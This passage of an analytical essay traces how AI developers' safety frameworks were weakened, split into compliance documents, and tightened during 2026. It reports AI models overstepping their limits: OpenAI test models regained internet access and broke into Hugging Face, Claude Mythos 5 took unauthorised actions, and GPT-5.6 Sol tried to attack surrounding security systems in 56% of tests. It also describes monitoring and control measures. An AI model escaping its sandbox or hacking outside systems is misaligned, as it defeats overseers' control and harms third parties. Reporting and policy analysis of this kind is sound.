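Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for models that reach its main thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. It may include background checks, insider-threat teams, and exercises in which testers imitate sophisticated hackers. Anthropic had narrowed its own promise about insiders eleven months earlier, under the same administration, so reduced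 federal pressure alone cannot explain both changes.

The new text is still vague in places. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the revision a meaningful improvement but notes that the two weapons thresholds differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", which the company does not clearly distinguish. The new governance section doesn't specify who can block a release. Google DeepMind also kept its competitor clause and now applies the same comparison with rivals to the lower weapons threshold.

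FSF 3.1 is evidence against the idea that companies would keep loosening their frameworks as long as the federal government did not regulate them. It does not show whether advocacy or regulation elsewhere prompted the changes, because the EU's duties and SB 53 both applied by then. According to the GovAI post, the clearer description of risk management helps readers see how Google meets some of its legal obligations.

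### Weakenings that companies did not announce

Companies were less likely to announce a weakening than a strengthening. Zhu checked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision, such as its changelog or blog post, would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. By this standard, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

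The gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%, if a company gets credit for naming the kind of commitment that changed without giving the direction. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve. The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but not that the reviews became less frequent.

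The share of weakenings that went unannounced was higher after the revocation. In October 2024, Anthropic failed to announce 21 of its 47 weakenings, or 45%. In the four later revisions, the three companies failed to announce 85 of 109, or 78%. Anthropic's own share rose to 77%, even though its explanation of RSP 3.0 was three times as long as its explanation of RSP 2.0. Google DeepMind did not fully announce any of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions.

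It is hard to infer a motive from this increase. A company that deliberately leaves a weakening out of its announcement must think that somebody would object, but that could be a legislator, a customer, a safety researcher or one of its own employees. The omission may also be accidental. Zhu does not infer intent and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about new features. The codes for announcements are also less reliable than those for direction. The two additional Claude models scored only 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, below the 0.667 that the method's inventor considers necessary for even tentative conclusions.

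### Assessments by other researchers

Human reviewers have also found that companies weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also examined how Google DeepMind's and xAI's 2025 revisions affected the scores, and every change they list lowered at least one. For example, xAI had committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards, but after its August revision it said only that it "may" give such testers fuller versions of its publications.

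This supports the direction of change Zhu found for FSF 3.0, but the two studies are not independent, because some of the examples Zhu used to calibrate the coding came from SaferAI's tables. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying the public text.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own as they approached specified dangers. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. By Zhu's figures, that erosion had begun by October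 2024.

A company that weakens many commitments may still have a stronger framework than most of its rivals. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's RSP 2.2 the highest score, 34%, and OpenAI's version 2 came second with 33%, even though OpenAI had just weakened 30 of the 32 commitments it changed. FSF 3.0 scored 20%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

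The scores also allow a rough comparison between frameworks written before governments asked for them and those written for the Seoul deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 29%, while the seven companies that first published in February 2025 average 17%. This fits the view that safety researchers shaped the early frameworks more than government requests did, although the first three companies also had more time to develop theirs. G42, which had help from METR and SaferAI, scored highest of the seven, at 24%. But SaferAI was grading a document it had helped to write, so the score is weak evidence that researchers' involvement matters more than who asked for the framework.

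## Evidence from compliance documents: what companies wrote when the law required it

SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice now require some of what AI companies used to publish by choice. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks to meet the new requirements and kept their voluntary ones, so readers can compare what each company writes for regulators with what it publishes for its own reasons. Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Meta changed their existing frameworks instead.

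### What California and the EU require

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The company must describe its capability thresholds, safeguards and security, and state who makes the decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it must also assess the risk from models it uses internally, and it may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

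SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and choose its safeguards, but it is more specific about which disasters count. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The list does not include manipulating people. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

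The EU Code is more detailed. It lists four risks that every company must assess, including harmful manipulation, and requires measurable tiers for each. Companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI, for one, publishes only a summary.

Both sets of rules cover revisions. California requires companies to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change. The EU Code requires them to keep a changelog and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. But Zhu points out that neither requires a company to list every promise it changed. Zhu examined three revisions from before SB 53 took effect and five from afterwards. Companies failed to announce 60% of the material changes in the earlier group and 67% in the later one.

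### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and would reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. OpenAI made a similar division between legal compliance and voluntary policy five months later.

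| Document | Dangers covered | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | The most severe, such as threats to human existence |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; sabotage and loss of control, including automated research; harmful manipulation | As defined by the laws it serves |
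| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (voluntary) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |

Anthropic's voluntary policy covers fewer dangers than its compliance framework but is aimed at larger disasters. In a footnote to RSP 3.4, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk and uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The researchers who designed the first frameworks worried most about these harms. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in February 2026 but still covers them in the compliance framework, which SB 53's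 definition gives it reason to do.

Manipulation is the clearest difference between Anthropic's compliance framework and its RSP. Anthropic did not list it among the risks when it announced the compliance framework, but version 1.1, on 2 March 2026, introduced what the company called "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation. The RSP had no such tiers when Anthropic published version 3.0 six days earlier, and its version history lists no such addition since. The thresholds in RSP 3.4 cover manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do, for example to the people testing it. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, also lists harmful manipulation only under the compliance framework. The EU Code is the most likely reason for the new tiers, since SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation.

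Other changes started in the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in RSP 3.3, on 26 May 2026. Thirteen days later it revised the compliance framework and described the change in almost the same words. RSP 3.4 followed on 8 July, and on 24 July Anthropic changed the compliance framework's threshold for automated research to match. If the RSP existed mainly to satisfy regulators, Anthropic would have more reason to start with the document that regulators read. This order favours the advocacy-driven account, but only modestly, because the same staff may work on both documents and legal review may take two weeks.

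The separation has also made some promises harder to track. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic said it would develop plans for auditing its security and expected them to include tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that this passage is missing from RSP 3.0. The nearest equivalent in the compliance framework is a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is vaguer, although California can enforce it. Anthropic did not mention this change in its announcement of RSP 3.0. It has also removed the first three versions of the compliance framework from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

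Anthropic also used the December announcement to ask for a federal law with "flexible, lightweight requirements" that the largest developers publish a framework, report test results, and protect whistleblowers. These requirements are much milder than the system of outside judges it recommended two months later in RSP 3.0. When the company addressed legislators directly, it asked for little more than it was already doing, as a company would if it wanted to shape the law to suit itself.

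### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

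Some of OpenAI's compliance document comes from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The document divides weapons risks into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry almost word for word. OpenAI also credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence, even though the company's legal department oversees updates to the document. So safety researchers' ideas had reached a text written for regulators. METR had encouraged this by publishing a sample framework (2025), based mainly on the EU Code, that any company could copy.

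The law had less effect on OpenAI's position on manipulation. OpenAI had voluntarily set levels for persuasion in 2023 and removed them in April 2025. Its compliance framework brought the subject back under the Code's term, harmful manipulation, but without any levels. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues, much as it did when it dropped persuasion, that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code seems to have added only a heading and a paragraph to what OpenAI has published on the subject, though the company may have given the AI Office more detail in private.

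The voluntary framework still contains at least one demanding promise that the compliance framework lacks, to halt development at a Critical threshold. In the compliance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not explicitly promise to stop developing one. When OpenAI later described its safeguards for Astra, it still cited the Preparedness Framework as requiring it to slow or stop work that it could not make safe. Keeping a promise that no law requires is some evidence for the advocacy-driven account, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI is now rewriting the document that contains the promise.

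OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is looser on competitors than its compliance framework, which has no competitor clause. If OpenAI used the clause, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the compliance framework, though OpenAI itself decides what "acceptable" means.

### Companies that changed their existing frameworks

Google appears to use the FSF for both purposes. Zhu looked for related documents from all twelve developers and lists none for Google, whose FSF 3.0 already shares wording with the EU Code. All three companies now cover manipulation somewhere, so the contrast between them is partly about which document they cover it in. Google still went further than OpenAI by setting a threshold.

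xAI changed its framework's name two days before SB 53 took effect. On 30 December 2025 its Risk Management Framework became the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the law's own term, "frontier AI framework". The changes to the text were mostly improvements: Zhu counted one weakened commitment, three strengthened and five added. The next revision, on 30 June 2026, weakened 24 and strengthened ten.

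One of those 24 changes made a promise less definite by putting it in legal language. xAI had said it would deploy only systems that were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. It replaced this limit with "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" that includes a margin of security. "Systemic risk" is the EU Code's term. The old limit was generous, but an outsider could check it. Zhu also found no published explanation for the June revision, although SB 53 requires a justification for material changes. The law does not define a material change, so xAI may believe it made none.

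Microsoft gave the clearest legal reason for loosening a promise. In February 2026 it changed its framework reviews from every six months to once a year, and attributed the change to "regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review every twelve months, so Microsoft had reduced its promise to the legal minimum. Of the regulation-driven and advocacy-driven accounts, only the first predicts this. But a promise to review a document is easy to keep, and in the same revision Microsoft strengthened four commitments, added eight and weakened nine.

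Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 is harder to attribute to the law. The company renamed its Frontier AI Framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dropping California's term. Zhu counted 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision, but the published figures don't show how many of them meet legal duties. Meta also changed its rule for models with a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Staff already had to reduce the risk to moderate levels under the old version, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Meta now needs strong evidence that its safeguards have done so and can withstand attack. SB 53 doesn't regulate which models a company may release, so it does not explain the change.

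Meta did become more open about its revisions. In March 2025 it replaced its first framework with a narrower text under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the abilities of the most advanced ones, just those that exceeded them. In 2026 Meta published a changelog that stated the new rule for high-risk models. The duty to justify changes may have encouraged this, although companies in general did not announce more of their changes after SB 53 took effect.

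### A separate purpose or less liability

A company that had written its framework only to meet or forestall legal demands could have retired it once a compliance framework existed, and saved the work of maintaining both. Anthropic instead published five more versions of the RSP in the seven months after its compliance framework appeared. It explained in RSP 3.4 that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritised most, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework was also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. A company with regulatory motives might give the same reasons, but the documents cover different dangers and use different definitions, which supports the companies' explanations.

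Lawyers may also have recommended the separation. SB 53 turns a published promise into a legal duty, so an ambitious framework exposes a company to more penalties than a modest one. The law firm ZwillGen advised large developers to compile their policies into a new, unified framework and follow it rigorously, because misleading statements could now bring civil liability. A company that keeps the RSP or the Preparedness Framework outside the official document can still make demanding promises, with less risk of being fined for breaking them. This protection is incomplete because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

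The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave the company a reason to think about liability. OpenAI denied the accusation but conceded that the Preparedness Framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

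Fifteen weeks later, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document SB 53 requires it to follow. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards without listing which ones each tier needs, and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. A critic would therefore find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken its framework. The timing doesn't prove that the accusation prompted the document, because a text covering two legal systems takes months to prepare and OpenAI may have started it before the accusation.

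Liability explains Anthropic's decision less well, because Anthropic separated its documents before SB 53 took effect and before anyone had accused a company of violating it. The separation still gave Anthropic more freedom. In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Less than ten weeks later, it dropped the promise to pause from the RSP, which it had left outside its official framework. It announced the change openly and explained it at length, roughly as the law would have required. But if a dangerous model had arrived before the change, Anthropic would have faced less legal risk in California for failing to pause.

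Both explanations can be true. Safety staff who want to make difficult promises may prefer to put them in a document that carries no fine for falling short, and lawyers prefer such a document for the same reason. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, described SB 53 as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Under a law like that, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to choose an easy plan, but researchers could keep a harder one in a separate voluntary policy.

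A company hoping to influence future laws would have another reason to keep both documents. Anthropic describes the RSP as "a model for industry-wide safety standards", and legislators are more likely to copy a framework that still exists. Keeping the documents separate is therefore evidence that companies want to do more than satisfy current law, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they are motivated by safety advocacy or by an interest in shaping future laws.

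The companies that revised a single document offer weak support for the view that later adopters respond more to regulation. Microsoft, xAI and Meta all first published frameworks for the Seoul deadline, and Zhu found no separate compliance framework from any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which each have two documents, had frameworks before Seoul, but so did Google DeepMind, which uses one. Even if the choice were unrelated to when a company first published, there would be a one-in-five chance that both companies with two documents came from the early three. Microsoft's explanation for its less frequent reviews is better evidence than the number of documents, because it shows Microsoft treating the legal minimum as a reason to promise less.

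## Evidence from 2026: what companies did as federal attention returned

Federal officials took a renewed interest in testing AI models in 2026. If companies had loosened their safety frameworks because federal pressure eased, they should have tightened them when it returned. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work and added safeguards that year, but mostly after their own models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published no new versions of their frameworks between 8 July and early December.

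### Federal steps before August

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, leads the evaluations. This kind of testing began under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and OpenAI signed an agreement in August 2024. The 2026 agreements therefore extended an arrangement that had survived the revocation.

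Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The White House had invited leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

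This order, number 14409, gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It also provides for a 30-day review window before release and for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating models before release, although CAISI already had agreements to do so. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval.

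Trump's order, like Biden's, contained no request for companies to produce safety frameworks. It dealt mainly with cyberattacks. The only framework version published since then is RSP 3.4 of 8 July, which still has no threshold for cyberattacks. That counts slightly against the idea that Anthropic writes its voluntary policy to suit the federal government, though Anthropic had only five weeks to respond.

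### The sequence from July to November

| Date in 2026 | Federal government | Companies and their employees |
|---|---|---|
| By late July | | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face; Anthropic reports two incidents |
| 28 July | | AI company employees publish a letter on pacing AI development |
| 7 August | | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cyber abilities |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces that it will rewrite the Preparedness Framework |
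| 1 September | | OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 12 September | | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators the access that employees have |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | |
| October | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | |
| 16 November | | OpenAI names four outside assessors |
| 30 November | | Anthropic delays training its next model |

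### OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. The models regained access to the internet and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

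On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model that played no part in the attack, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Preparedness Framework required this response, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

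Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the rewrite. It gave three reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the Hugging Face incident, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. It mentioned no law or government. The new framework is supposed to cover safeguards across training and release. Version 2 left a gap because it required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A company that learns from experience would fix that gap whatever its original reason for having a framework.

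The safeguards OpenAI introduced that summer delayed training and raised computing costs. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the system flags a serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

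On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. In expert tests, Astra combined flaws in a protected browser so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. But in the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. OpenAI had therefore slowed down while it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold, much as Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary.

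OpenAI based its case for release partly on a test modeled on the Hugging Face attack. The company gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and decided what result was good enough, as the framework allows.

No government had asked for these costly safeguards, which would normally support the advocacy account. The break-in makes them much weaker evidence, because almost any company would act after its models had attacked another business. If, for illustration, 90% of companies motivated by safety advocacy and 80% of those motivated by regulation would have announced a rewrite, the announcement favours the advocacy account by only about 1.1 to 1.

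OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. Not For Private Gain points out that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions when it restructured. On 2 August, the European Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU's rules. In the June order, Trump had told the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction seems aimed at deliberate hackers, but a company whose models had just broken into a computer would want to show that it took the matter seriously.

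OpenAI has not published the rewritten framework, which would show which of these pressures influenced its content. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release but is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

### Employees and the preparedness team

Employees of AI companies were pressing for slower development three weeks before OpenAI announced the rewrite. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter could have had some influence on OpenAI. But its signers were asking a government for help, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the companies themselves as having joined forces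 to sign it, so it is hard to treat the letter as staff forcing reluctant executives to act.

There is better evidence of how much influence safety staff had at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI became more cautious only after the hacking, though safety staff had asked for caution months earlier. This counts against the advocacy-driven account as an explanation of OpenAI's behaviour in 2026, although the company might not have known how to respond without its safety staff's earlier work.

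OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened to the team behind the framework. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, and described the change as streamlining before a public share offering. An OpenAI spokesperson answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

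The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that different people are responsible for different dangers and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way. The answer matters for the advocacy-driven account, because staff who each look after one danger may find it harder to defend the framework as a whole. But if safety staff did lose influence in July, it is difficult to credit them with the costly safeguards of August.

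### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they committed to four layers of control:

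- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this work.

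The accord creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

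None of the accord's four layers requires a company to set a capability threshold or to stop when a model reaches one, so a company could sign the accord and leave its framework unchanged. The White House commitments of 2023 did not include these requirements either, though the accord adds audits and board oversight.

OpenAI had announced its rewrite six weeks earlier, so the signing cannot have prompted it. Safety incidents probably prompted both. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and its clause about hacking matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Federal attention and company safeguards therefore both increased in 2026, but one did not necessarily cause the other. This means 2026 was not simply the reverse of January 2025, when federal pressure fell for a reason unrelated to the companies' conduct.

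The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied pressure with more legal force. According to CBS News, it confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry had begun in the summer, so OpenAI may have known about it before announcing the rewrite. But the FTC was looking for violations of consumer protection law, which covers misleading statements. A company worried about having made such statements might promise less in public, so the inquiry is not a clear reason to expect stricter frameworks.

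### Outside assessors at OpenAI

The accord had its most visible effect on outside checks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its promise of independent audits from the Preparedness Framework. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presented this as keeping its commitment under the accord.

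The idea predated the accord. OpenAI said on 18 August that it intended to involve external organisations. Anthropic then promised to give embedded evaluators the access its employees have, and on 12 September Altman promised the same. On 22 September, a week before the signing, OpenAI published principles for such assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

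OpenAI delivered a narrower programme in November than Altman had promised. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will work under "scoped rules of access", but Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

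Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but he noted that the company cited the accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. He took this as a retreat to the easier commitment. His reading fits the regulation-driven account well, because Microsoft had similarly cut its framework reviews to the legal minimum. That account fits less well with the facts that Altman made his pledge to match a rival and that the current assessors come from the community that designed the frameworks.

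### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic slowed its training twice in 2026. The first slowdown followed two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios, the models had been running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

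Anthropic paused that summer even though it had removed its general promise to pause from the RSP in February. OpenAI, which had kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level, slowed down by about as much. The difference between the two texts therefore had little visible effect on what the companies did, which is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from the wording of frameworks alone.

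The second slowdown is more informative because no incident preceded it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He said the decision was not a response to any incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, away from the teams that build its models.

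Amodei also used the announcement to call for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the leading companies. He described Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following these rules voluntarily. Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing down before its summer incidents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wrote in early June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules.

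These proposals go much further than the "flexible, lightweight requirements" Anthropic asked Congress for in December 2025, and they also go further than its own practice. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A company that only wanted its existing practice made law would have no reason to ask for a wait four to six times as long. But it might still prefer such a law to slowing down alone, because the law would also slow its rivals. The proposal is therefore consistent with both a long-held wish for binding rules and a leading company's wish to slow down without losing its lead.

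Expected regulation explains the delay poorly, because the accord did not require a delay and the administration was telling companies to police themselves. Criticism from safety advocates explains it better. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the announcement, and in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei may have agreed with the critics or may have wanted to answer them, but either way the pressure came from people worried about AI safety, not from the government. The delay is therefore among the better evidence for the advocacy-driven account.

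Anthropic's share sale could have affected the timing. The company announced the delay later in the month, after selling the shares, so the delay cannot have been a way to attract buyers. But an executive who expected investors to dislike a delay would have had a reason to wait until after the sale. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise doesn't show that investors value caution. In September, by contrast, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.
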